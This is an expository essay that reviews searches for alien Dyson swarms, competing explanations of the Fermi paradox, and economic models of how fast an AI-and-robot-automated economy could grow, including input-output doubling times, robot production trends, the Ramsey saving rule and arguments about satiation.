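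Project Hephaistos looks for swarms around individual stars. In 2024 the project picked seven candidates from about five million stars within roughly a thousand light-years. All seven are red dwarfs that emit more infrared light than expected, and the excess matches what a partial swarm at 100 to 300 kelvin would emit.

Within weeks, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024) offered a more ordinary explanation in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*. They found radio sources close to three of the seven stars, two of them about five arcseconds away, and they attribute the extra infrared to distant, dusty galaxies almost directly behind the stars. WISE blurs together anything within 6 to 12 arcseconds, so it would record star and galaxy as one object. Based on their estimate of how densely such galaxies cover the sky, a few thousand of the five million stars should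 have one within five arcseconds by chance, so seven misleading cases are not surprising.

Work published in 2026 mostly supports the same conclusion. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites a separate 2024 estimate by Blain that such galaxies are common enough in the WISE catalogue for chance alignments to explain all seven candidates. The project's third paper, *Project Hephaistos* (2026), adds new observations of the candidates, which now number ten. Its fourth, also titled *Project Hephaistos* (2026), reports James Webb Space Telescope observations of two candidates and cites evidence that an active galaxy lies behind at least some of the stars on the original list. Even without a known contaminant, a candidate is far from a confirmed Dyson swarm, because infrared excess has several natural causes. No search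 has yet confirmed one.

Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at Manchester and one of Ren's co-authors, thinks the searches have targeted the wrong temperatures. They can detect only structures at about 100 to 600 kelvin (Garrett 2026, *Slysh haloes*). By Landauer's formula, a computer at 10 kelvin can erase thirty times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature. An efficient civilisation might therefore put its computers far from its star, where sunlight is weak. A small body orbiting a star like the Sun settles at about 278 kelvin divided by the square root of its distance in astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), or about 28 kelvin at 100 units.

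Cold machines would release the same total heat as warm ones, but at longer, submillimetre wavelengths, so they would not be faint. They would need enormous radiators, about 425 square metres per watt at 12 kelvin, compared with a thousandth of a square metre at room temperature. Garrett estimates that existing surveys of nearby stars could reveal cold structures releasing about 10^20 watts, which is some five million times humanity's energy use but a tiny fraction of a star's output.

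The astronomer Jason Wright has argued for hot machinery rather than cold, because cold radiators take so much material. For a complete shell, doubling the computing rate by running colder takes sixteen times the mass. Garrett accepts the calculation but doubts that a long-lived civilisation would be short of mass. Until someone searches for cold machinery, though, we can infer little from existing surveys about civilisations that run their computers cold to save energy.

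### Four readings of the silence

The simplest explanation for the silence is that nobody is there. Intelligent life may be so rare that no civilisation has arisen close enough, and early enough, for its works to be visible from Earth. The silence would then not be evidence about what civilisations choose, because there would be no choices to observe.

A quite different possibility is that they exist and spread so fast that almost nobody sees them coming. Suppose a civilisation a billion light-years away starts to expand at speed v. The light from its first works arrives after a billion years. If v is half the speed of light, c, its settlers arrive a billion years after that, which leaves plenty of time to notice them. At 99% of light speed the warning shrinks to about ten million years. The same reasoning works for space. After a time t the light fills a sphere of radius ct and the settlers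 a sphere of radius vt, so the share of places that can see the civilisation without yet belonging to it is

1 − (v/c)³

A civilisation expanding at half the speed of light has not yet reached 87.5% of the space from which it can be seen. At 99% of the speed of light, that share falls to 3%. (These figures ignore the expansion of the universe.) Almost everyone within sight of a very fast expander would therefore already have met it, and a species like ours could hardly have evolved in territory that another civilisation had taken over.

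Olson, the physicist whose expansion models supplied the guesses about burning matter, puts numbers on this in *Estimates for the Number of Visible Galaxy-Spanning Civilizations and the Cosmological Expansion of Life*. He starts from the observation that the Milky Way seems untouched. If galaxy-spanning civilisations were common, and even some of them went on to other galaxies, one would probably have arrived here by now. That limits how often they appear. He works through 81 scenarios, varying assumptions such as the speed of expansion and how unusual humanity's position is. In nearly all the plausible ones, the nearest visible civilisation is so far away that the expansion of the universe affects its distance. He also finds that a telescope of limited range is more likely to find a cluster of altered galaxies than a single altered galaxy.

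So on Olson's models, astronomers should expect to find no sign of aggressive expanders in nearby galaxies even if they exist. His inference depends on some civilisations continuing to expand after they have filled their own galaxy. If all of them stopped at the edge of their own galaxy, an untouched Milky Way would be much weaker evidence about how common they are elsewhere.

Aestivation is a third interpretation, and the objection by Bennett's group makes it the weakest on physical grounds. A modified version could survive, in which civilisations use their resources very slowly and give off little heat. But they would still have to gather those resources without leaving traces.

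The remaining explanation is that civilisations choose limits or have limits forced on them. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed this in their 2009 paper *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*. They argue that the paradox rests on an assumption that civilisations keep growing exponentially. Human experience suggests that such growth can exhaust the resources it depends on. Other civilisations may therefore have grown slowly and never spread through the galaxy, or grown quickly and collapsed.

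Exponential growth in the use of matter and energy must end, if only because the speed of light limits how fast a civilisation can reach new resources. But a civilisation could fill a galaxy without exponential growth. A settlement front moving at a hundredth of light speed would cross the Milky Way in ten million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. The sustainability solution therefore requires more than slower growth. Civilisations would have to stop expanding almost completely, or collapse before they get far.

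Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett propose a mechanism in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (2022). They start from research finding that a city twice as large tends to have more than twice the economic output and energy use. If growth accelerates with size like this, the equations reach infinity at a finite date. A city can postpone that date by innovating, but each innovation has to follow the last more quickly. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a planet whose inhabitants are all connected behaves like one huge city. Eventually crises would arrive faster than innovations, and the civilisation would burn out. If it saw this coming, it could give up growth in favour of stability and well-being, which is the "awakening" of the title. Either outcome would make it hard to detect from afar.

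Extrapolating from cities to planets is bold, and the extrapolation is even weaker for a superintelligent civilisation. Burnout happens when problems arrive faster than people can solve them, but machines that think faster would also find solutions sooner. A stable civilisation might also send out probes without growing much at home. Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates suggest that sending them would take a negligible share of its energy.

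Choosing limits and aestivating have a further weakness as explanations of an empty sky, because each works only if nearly every civilisation goes along with it. If a thousand civilisations lived quietly, one exception could still fill the galaxy, as in Hanson's theory of a race to settle, where the exceptions are the ones that spread. Sandberg and colleagues accept this, and suppose that one old civilisation might enforce quiet over a very large region. The silence would then result from one civilisation's choice, and would be little evidence of what the others prefer.

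Finding nothing does little to separate these readings, because all of them predict it. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If we were certain to find nothing in an empty universe, and 90% likely to find nothing in one where every civilisation holds back, then finding nothing would shift the odds towards the empty universe by a factor of only 10/9. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on prior beliefs about how often life starts and how often civilisations hold back. The searches are evidence against common, nearby civilisations that use most of a galaxy's light and give off warm waste heat, but none of the four readings includes such civilisations.

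More specific observations would distinguish them better. The aestivation paper suggests looking for galaxies that lose less gas than expected, and for clusters more massive than standard cosmology predicts. Civilisations that use their resources slowly and run cold machines might show up as a submillimetre glow around nearby red dwarfs. Those that expand fast might show up as a distant patch of sky in which many neighbouring galaxies are altered in the same way. A civilisation that had settled permanently for one planet and a modest energy supply would leave none of these signs.

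## How fast an automated economy could grow

A civilisation has to build up an industry before it can spread through a galaxy, and the only industry we can study is our own. World output has rarely grown by more than a few per cent a year. Economists often attribute this to the supply of labour, because new machines need people to run them and the population grows slowly however much anyone invests.

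If machines could do all human work, workers would become one more product that the economy builds for itself. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, start with an economy in which nobody invents anything new. Firms invest part of their output in ordinary equipment and part in computers that run AI workers. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

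where c is the cost of enough computing to do one person's job and s is the share of output that goes into investment. Using 2023 chip prices and a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power (10^15 operations a second), they put c at about $15,000. The economy would then need to invest only a fifth of its output, as many Western countries have done.

This result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing, c would be $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out the cost of robot bodies and assume that equipment hardly wears out. If it wore out at 30% a year, the share of output that had to be invested would double to two-fifths.

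New ideas would speed growth up further. A second factory of the same design only doubles output, but a larger economy also pays for more research, and a better design improves every factory. Doubling all the inputs therefore more than doubles output. Once investment can expand all the inputs, including labour, each doubling of the economy comes sooner than the last. But good ideas get harder to find and some inputs, such as land, stay fixed, both of which work against this acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would still accelerate if doubling the machines and AI workers raised output by at least 60% without any new ideas.

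*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a sceptical essay from the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, stresses that rich countries struggle to sustain even 3% growth a year. But none of those economies could build their own workers, so their record is weak evidence about one that could. It is a better reason to be wary of the models, since nobody has tested them at growth rates anywhere near 30%.

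### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, outlines how such growth might unfold. They expect the growth to start later than the intelligence explosion and to be slower at first, because companies would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

Before capable robots are plentiful, AI could direct human workers. Cameras and microphones would let it watch each worker and give advice, and it could coordinate whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar get a gain of about tenfold by multiplying three factors: two from more productive workers, three from better-run firms, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. A forum version of their note suggests that physical output could rise this much within a few years.

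That estimate looks high. It relies partly on the finding that top firms are about three times as productive as the average one. Some of that gap comes from location, pricing and measurement errors, which better management can't remove. Producing ten times as much would also require far more steel and electricity, and power stations take years to build however well AI directs the builders.

Once robots can do all physical work, they can build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. First, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022. At that rate, they could produce the value of those buildings and equipment in about two years. Round-the-clock work and better management might cut this to a year or less. Second, they estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot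 that did six times the work of a labourer on $40,000 a year would do so in five months. New factories would lengthen this to between one and two years, and free AI planning might bring it back to about one year. They put less weight on this method, and at one point give the initial doubling time more loosely as "a few years".

Robots would also become cheaper to make as factories gained experience. In most of the industries Davidson and Hadshar looked at, costs halve after production doubles one to ten times. They expect the growth rate of the robot population to double after every one to five doublings in its size. If it took three, and the robots started by doubling every year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three would take eighteen months, and the total would never exceed six years, however many doublings followed. Physical limits would stop this growth before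 then. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 10^14 robots, each using as much energy as a human body. Together they would use 10^16 watts, about 500 times humanity's present energy use.

Davidson and Hadshar imagine this process ending in nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything that physics allows. They take days or weeks as a limit on how fast the number of robots might eventually double, because small things can copy themselves quickly. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

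The comparison with animals is much weaker evidence than the factory data. Rats double in six weeks only if they have plenty of food, and the crops that feed them take months to grow. Rats also don't have to make steel or computer chips. As Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge, any necessary part of the economy that improved more slowly than robots would hold back the rest. Some data support a starting doubling time of about a year, but an eventual doubling time of days is a conjecture about technology that doesn't exist.

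### How Binder calculates the maximum growth rate

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses much more detailed data to calculate the one-year doubling time quoted earlier. He relies on input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Statisticians build these tables by asking businesses what they buy and from whom, then adding up the answers by industry. A column for aluminium smelting might show how much ore, electricity and machining go into each dollar's worth of aluminium. In 1945 Leontief used such tables to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points.

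Other tables record the buildings and equipment each industry has and how quickly they wear out. With both kinds of data, Binder can estimate how fast the whole set of industries could reproduce itself if labour were not a constraint.

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. Each machine in the steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, and each machine in the workshop builds two new machines a year, using 5 tonnes of steel for each. One machine in ten wears out every year, and new machines start work at the end of the year.

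With 100 machines, the fastest plan puts 50 in the steelworks and 50 in the workshop. The steelworks make 500 tonnes of steel, exactly enough for the workshop's 100 new machines. Ten old machines wear out, so the economy begins the next year with 190. It grows by 90% a year and doubles in about 13 months. If 80 of the 100 machines were in the steelworks, the workshop could build only 40 new ones, much of the steel would go to waste, and the economy would grow by 30%.

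For hundreds of industries, the same condition takes the form

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. For each unit of output, A gives the materials an industry uses up, D the equipment it must replace and K the equipment it must have. gKx is the new equipment needed for every industry to grow at rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest rate such an economy can sustain. In the two-product economy, building m machines a year takes 5m tonnes of steel. The steelworks needs 0.5m machines to make that steel and the workshop needs another 0.5m, for a total of m. The new machines must cover growth and wear, so m = (g + 0.1)m, which gives g = 0.9.

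Binder gets his figure of roughly a year by applying this to American data on 402 industries in 2017. Tables for other rich countries give similar results. He assumes that AI and robots can do every job in these industries but otherwise keeps the production methods of 2017.

His more technical version, the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses 398 industries and adds the costs one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into months.

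| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do today | Plants staffed round the clock | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Also the cost of robots and computers | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Also delays in construction and delivery | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
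| Also consumption, at an illustrative level | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, because machines still have to cool down and tools still wear out.

Robots and computers add little to the doubling time. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and works almost continuously, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. But a new robot also needs a factory to work in and electricity to run on, and these take much longer to reproduce, so its payback time is a poor guide to how fast the economy would grow. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, the economy would double in just over two years with plants running as they do today.

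### Ore, oil and building time

Rapid growth would force miners to use poorer deposits. Binder finds that poorer metal deposits would hardly slow growth, because all mining is only about 1% of American output. He estimates that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings of the economy, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. Together these increases would lengthen the doubling time by little more than a week.

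The Foundation for American Innovation's essay includes the objection that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce thirty times today's output. But an economy can switch materials. Copper, for instance, would become a serious problem at about ten times today's stock of equipment, when miners would be running out of ore they could process by ordinary methods, but aluminium can replace it in most wiring. The objection also concerns how large the economy can get, not how fast it can grow. Thirtyfold growth is about five doublings, which would take around six years at a little over a year each.

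Oil is scarcer. Binder estimates that building four times today's stock of equipment with present methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal is plentiful, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. If the economy switched entirely to electricity, its doubling time with round-the-clock staffing would rise from about 11 months to 17 with nuclear power, or 18 with solar panels and batteries. The solar figure is probably too optimistic, because it includes only four hours of storage, which isn't enough to run factories through the night.

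Construction delays become more costly the faster an economy grows. A plant that takes two years to build is a minor expense when the economy grows by 3% a year. When the economy doubles every ten months, the same steel and machinery could have produced more than their own value elsewhere while the plant was unfinished. If r is the growth rate without delays and L is the delay in years, the actual growth rate g satisfies

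g = r × e^(−gL)

With r at 1 and a delay of one year, g is about 0.57. Making all the equipment twice as productive would raise r to 2 but g only to about 0.85. This is another reason to doubt that the economy could double in days, unless builders could also shorten every important delay to days.

Binder assumes robot crews could build factories in three to six months, compared with one to two years for most factories today. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, so six months is possible for some plants, but Binder assumes this speed would become normal. If buildings instead tied up materials for an average of two years, the doubling time with round-the-clock staffing would be roughly a year and a half.

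Advanced computer chips may be the hardest case, since chip plants are slow to build and start up, and an average over hundreds of industries could hide a shortage of one product. Binder would presumably reply that chips are only a small part of the economy's output, so the economy could build far more chip plants than it needed at first. That addresses the cost of chips, but not how quickly their makers could train suppliers and get new plants working.

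Other considerations suggest that Binder's estimate is too slow. Present production methods suit an economy with expensive workers and cheap loans. Firms provide offices, driver's cabs and canteens, which robots don't need. They also buy machines that last for decades. If output doubled every year, the economy would grow a billionfold over a machine's thirty-year life, so a flimsier machine that was cheaper to build would be the better choice.

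In a later part of the series, Binder allows methods to adapt to these conditions. He also lets the economy bring back methods from as far back as 1947, which used more labour and less equipment. If labour had been free, American industry could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast in 1947 as in 2017, because manufacturers replaced workers with machinery in the years between. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. This estimate is less certain than the one-year figure because he has to guess how much cheaper and flimsier each machine could be, and to compare goods that have changed a great deal in seventy years.

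### How much the economy reinvests

The results above, apart from the last row of the table, assume that people consume nothing beyond what production requires. In practice, they would consume part of the output. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment. Binder calculates that if an automated economy reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months, as would the supply of goods and services for people.

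That figure seems to leave out construction delays and more expensive energy. The growth rate is roughly the maximum rate multiplied by the reinvestment share, which is the share of output reinvested after replacing worn-out equipment. With all the costs in the table and round-the-clock staffing, halving reinvestment lengthens the doubling time from 14 months to 28.

Over ten years, an economy with the 14-month doubling time would grow about 365-fold if it reinvested everything, 19-fold if it reinvested half, and little more than threefold if it reinvested a fifth. In the last case output would rise by about 12% a year, well below the usual threshold for explosive growth, which would require reinvesting about 45%. All of these outcomes are physically and technically possible, so the pace of growth would depend mainly on how much people chose to reinvest. They might reinvest less if they felt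 they had enough, or more if they feared that a rival would outgrow them.

Binder thinks demand for goods would last for some time, because giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But that's only three or four doublings, so by his figures an economy reinvesting half its output could produce that much within about six years of reaching full speed.

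An automated economy would not start out growing at its maximum rate, because today's economy has plenty of homes, shops and hospitals but too few factories that make machinery. In this it resembles the version of the two-product economy with too many machines in the steelworks. Machinery accounts for about 1% of American output and would make up 17% in the fastest-growing economy. Construction would rise from about 5% to 20%.

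Binder modelled this change with a simpler table of 71 industries. In the model, electricity output takes about four years to double, because power stations need so much equipment, and then two years to double again. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, and factories might well employ more people than before until robots could replace them. Many people might therefore experience the first few years of the industrial explosion as a building boom with rising prices.

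How much the economy reinvests matters less in these early years than later. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity takes about seven years to double even if the economy reinvests only 30% of its output and new equipment takes a year on average to enter service. Reinvesting more than about 70% doesn't help, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster.

### Tasks that still need people

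All these figures assume that machines can do every job that production requires. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), examines what happens if they can't. In their model, every task is a potential weak link, because output can't exceed what the scarcest task allows. For example, a builder with unlimited bricks but no electrician can't finish a house.

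The strength of this effect depends on a number that economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, production follows a fixed recipe. At one or above, no task is essential. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all spending, output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

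Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ. With that value, output would rise by only 18% if AI did half of all paid work, about a third of the economy, at infinite speed and no cost. If σ were 0.75, output would more than triple.

The formula holds labour in the remaining tasks fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider the case where people displaced by AI move to the jobs that are left. Suppose machines take over nine-tenths of all tasks and σ is one-third. If the same people go on doing the remaining tenth, output triples. If everyone else joins them, it rises about 32-fold. Spread over ten years, the first increase is growth of 12% a year and the second 41%, so the dispute over explosive growth depends partly on how easily displaced workers could retrain.

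Binder makes the same point assuming that production needs every task in fixed proportions. If people must still do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could join those already doing it and together supply twenty times as much, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. He expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then.

Jones and Tonetti do let workers change tasks when they simulate the future, and growth still accelerates slowly. In one simulation, machines improve relative to people as quickly as they have across American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes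 infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The paper is preliminary, and some of its data are uncertain. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one had become. If automation actually happened at half the estimated pace, the minimum gap they infer between machines' progress and people's would almost disappear for business as a whole. They also fix investment at 20% of output, so their simulated economies can't invest a larger share when robots are cheap.

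In both simulations, machines take over one task after another, at speeds based on the past, whereas Binder starts with AI that can already do any job a person can. When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines eventually take over every task, their model also produces explosive growth. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long full automation would take, which can't be determined from input-output tables.

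The disagreement is also partly about what to measure. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include comforting a patient with dementia, teaching a kindergarten class and rewiring an old building. All of these count towards national income, but only rewiring resembles anything a robot factory needs, and a new factory could have wiring that robots can easily install. The stock of factories could therefore double every year while schools and care homes changed slowly, and national income might not reflect how much industry had grown.

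Erdil and Besiroglu review nine arguments against explosive growth and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. One is that customers might prefer goods and services made by people, but they reply that many objections of this kind underestimate an AI that could fully substitute for a person. They take regulation more seriously because it could limit growth if governments enforced it together for decades, though they doubt governments would keep it up that long. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

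Binder's calculations don't give such odds. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair. He shows that factories could reproduce themselves in about a year if machines did all the work and their owners chose to expand, but judging how likely each of those conditions is requires other kinds of evidence.

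### How fast robot production is growing now

Real factories are still far from these rates. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) find that yearly production doubles about every three years on average across five types of robot.

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | about 16,000 | 6 months |
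| Four-legged | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drone | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière warn against reading the humanoid figure as the start of explosive growth. Production is easy to double from a few hundred machines, and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, since few of them can yet do useful work. Robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, show how slowly demand grows when robots can do only a limited range of jobs.

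Denain and Rivière use wartime production to show what a sudden rise in demand could do. American production of fighter planes was growing by a quarter each year before the country mobilised for the Second World War, and nearly tripled each year afterwards. Synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to more than quadrupling each year, though the industry still took four years to build. A similar acceleration today would cut the doubling time for drones, wheeled robots and arms to between 10 and 16 months, close to Binder's figure for a whole economy.

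The physical obstacles are fairly ordinary. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Precision gears would run short first. The world makes enough suitable gears for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, if none went to other uses. Building ten million humanoids a year would take about twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and up to 120,000 workers, a small workforce by the standards of the car industry.

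Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Binder's figure of tens of millions of robots within a few years is at or above the top of that range, but the two estimates aren't quite comparable. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly ignore robots that help build other robots, whereas Binder assumes full automation from the start.

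Wartime growth is also easier than the growth Binder describes. America multiplied its aircraft production by converting car factories and taking workers and metal from other industries. An automated economy that doubled every year would have to double its mines, power stations and machine-tool makers too, so it couldn't keep growing by taking resources from elsewhere. A surge in robot production could therefore happen without an industrial explosion. Electricity production would be a better test, since in Binder's model it is among the slowest essential industries to expand.

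## Saving, spending and having enough in economic theory

Economists have a formula for how much of its output a society would choose to reinvest, and therefore how fast an automated economy would grow. It suggests that ordinary diminishing returns to wealth would slow growth considerably but leave it far above today's rate, and that only near-complete satiation would stop it.

### The Ramsey rule

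Economists call the formula the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who published a theory of saving in 1928. A family can consume a little more this year, or invest the money and consume the proceeds next year. Investing earns a return, r. But the family is impatient, so it values next year's consumption less than this year's, by a rate p. It also expects to be richer next year, and extra consumption is worth less to people who already have more.

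The number h measures how quickly that value falls. If consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by about h%. So if the family's consumption grows at rate g, the value of an extra unit falls at rate h × g. As long as r is larger than p + hg, the family gains by saving more. Extra saving makes next year richer compared with this year, which raises g, so the family stops when the two sides are equal:

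r = p + hg, or g = (r − p) / h

With a return of 5%, impatience of 1% and an h of 2, the rule gives growth of 2% a year. Income per person in the richest countries has grown at about that rate since 1900, so these values are not absurd, though other combinations would fit just as well.

If an economy doubles every year when it reinvests everything, r is ln 2, or about 69%, with continuous compounding. The results below are for different values of h, with p still at 1%. The share of output reinvested is g divided by r.

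| h | Value of one more unit after consumption doubles | Growth rate | Doubling time | Share of output reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a half | 68% | 1 year | 99% |
| 2 | a quarter | 34% | 2 years | 49% |
| 4 | a sixteenth | 17% | 4 years | 25% |

Economists usually choose values of h in roughly this range. If h is 4, growth is below the usual threshold for explosive growth but still about six times as fast as today's. H would have to be about 23 to bring growth down to 3% a year. At that value, one doubling of consumption would reduce the worth of the next unit to less than an eight-millionth of what it was before, and few people value money that way.

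Impatience makes much less difference. If p were 5% instead of 1%, growth with an h of 2 would fall only from 34% to 32%. Fear of losing investments could matter more. If people saw a 20% chance each year of losing everything they had invested, they would act as if they were more impatient, and growth would fall to 24%. A tax on half of the return would cut growth to about 17%, provided the government spent the proceeds on consumption.

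Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, apply the same reasoning to machines that keep getting better at building machines, so the return rises year after year. Even though people will be rich anyway, if h stays fixed, the share of income they reinvest settles near 1/h, however high the return goes. People with an h of 4 would keep reinvesting about a quarter of their income, and growth would keep speeding up. Trammell and Korinek find that saving can fall fast enough to prevent this only if h rises without limit as people get richer.

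Saving depends on who receives the income. People who live on wages save less than people who live on investments, so a shift of income from workers to owners would tend to raise saving. But the shift could lower saving if most of the machines belong to retired people who want to spend their money soon.

### What satiation would do to the rule

Ramsey assumed that enjoyment has a maximum, which he called Bliss, and that a nation saves to reach it. In the rule, h rises without limit as consumption approaches the level at which enjoyment reaches that maximum.

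Suppose people would have enough at ten times today's consumption, and the value of one more unit falls in a straight line to zero at that point. When consumption reached eight times today's level, h would be 4 and the economy would grow at 17% a year. At 9.5 times, h would be 19 and growth would be below 4%. At 9.9 times, h would be 99 and growth under 1%. The economy would therefore grow very fast for most of the way to ten times today's consumption, and then almost stop growing.

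A tenfold rise takes just over three doublings, so an economy that doubled every two years would reach this limit in about seven years. At that pace, a thousandfold rise would take about 20 years and a millionfold rise about 40. So if satiation is real, it could end the industrial explosion within the lifetime of people who saw it begin, even if the limit is much higher than tenfold.

### Vollrath's case that people would have enough

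In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson considered whether world output might grow by 30% a year at some time before 2100, and several economists commented on his work. Dietrich Vollrath of the University of Houston, whose book *Fully Grown* treats slow growth as a sign of success, made the strongest case for satiation. Assuming AI could replace people in every task, he put the chance of explosive growth at about 20% for productivity and essentially zero for output.

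Productivity is output per unit of input. When it rises, people can make more with the same inputs, or make the same amount with fewer. Vollrath imagines a worker who starts at 21 while productivity is rising by 30% a year. Even if only a third of the gain reaches wages, her pay doubles every seven years, so by 35 she earns four times her starting pay. She could then retire, work 15 hours a week, or take every other year off. If people cut back on work and equipment as fast as productivity rose, output wouldn't grow.

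Vollrath has since given a similar example about land. If AI made farming ten times as productive, the world could grow ten times as much food, but it already grows enough for everyone. People might prefer to grow the same amount on a tenth of the land. Capability would then have increased greatly while resource use fell, a possibility that forecasts of output leave out.

In his other argument, he treats most goods as complements, meaning that people want some of each and that more of one is a poor substitute for another. When factories became very good at making refrigerators, people spent the savings on holidays, surgery and classes rather than on more refrigerators. So as a product gets cheaper, its share of total spending shrinks, and further improvements in it matter less.

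Suppose, for example, that people want factory goods and personal care in equal amounts, and that each takes half of their spending at the start. Productivity in factories doubles every year, while a carer can look after only as many people as before. Total consumption rises by 33% in the first year, because factory goods need only half the resources they did, and then by 20%, 11%, 6% and 3%. After five years nearly all spending goes on care, and consumption can never more than double from its original level. If productivity in care rose by 10% a year, overall growth would settle near 10% instead of zero.

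Benjamin Jones of Northwestern notes in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* that an Illinois farmer set a record in 2018 by harvesting 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. But farming, which used to be about half of the economy, is now only a couple of per cent of it, so even productivity gains this large barely affect national income. The price of computing has also collapsed, yet American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed.

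Vollrath expects people to go further and seek out goods that machines can't improve. He doesn't want a more efficient dinner with his wife, for example. He guesses that people in a very productive economy would turn back to traditional methods, and that sellers would advertise how inefficient their products were. He sums up his view with a line from the economist Alex Tabarrok: "The growth rate in heaven is zero."

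Some models in which rapid growth starts easily leave this problem out. One is Epoch AI's GATE model, which simulates how AI might automate an economy. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth takes off more easily in GATE than expected, and that the model supports much larger investments in AI than companies make today. But GATE in effect treats everything people consume as a single good, so spending can't shift towards services that improve slowly.

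Complementary goods hold growth down only if machines fail to improve some of them. The argument also gives no estimate of how low the resulting growth rate would be. Someone in a farming society could have used it to argue that growth of 3% a year was impossible, and would have been wrong, because other industries improved as farming shrank. An AI that could replace people in every task could presumably also provide care, unless customers insisted on a human being, as some would. Trammell and Korinek think childcare, sport and religious services may keep their human workers, noting that people still spend a good deal on horses and sailing boats long after engines replaced them for most purposes.

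### Davidson's replies

In the emails that followed, Davidson first raised global poverty. World average income is about a sixth of the American average, so output could grow about sixfold just by raising everyone to the American average. Vollrath called this a good counter-argument, but added that if output grew by 30% a year, everyone would soon be rich enough for satiation to matter.

Davidson then pointed to people who already live on ten to a thousand times the American average. If everyone consumed as much as they do, output would be 60 to 6,000 times as high. Vollrath objected that Jeff Bezos has roughly 60,000 times as much wealth as he does, but not 60,000 times as many refrigerators. He said the very rich buy things that take a lot of labour, such as a suit made from yarn hand-spun by villagers in Peru, which can't be mass-produced without losing its appeal. Davidson replied that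 if everyone could afford what Bezos buys, people would still be consuming thousands of times more. Vollrath accepted that consumption could rise this much, but not that productivity would, because each item would take so much work to make.

Davidson observed that if robots did the work, people could take as much leisure as they liked without reducing output. Vollrath agreed that machines would probably replace human labour eventually, but said people might still choose to own fewer machines: "How many robot servants can one family use?" The young woman who retires at 35 slows growth only while the economy needs her labour. After that, the case for slow growth depends entirely on whether the owners of the robots want more of what robots can make.

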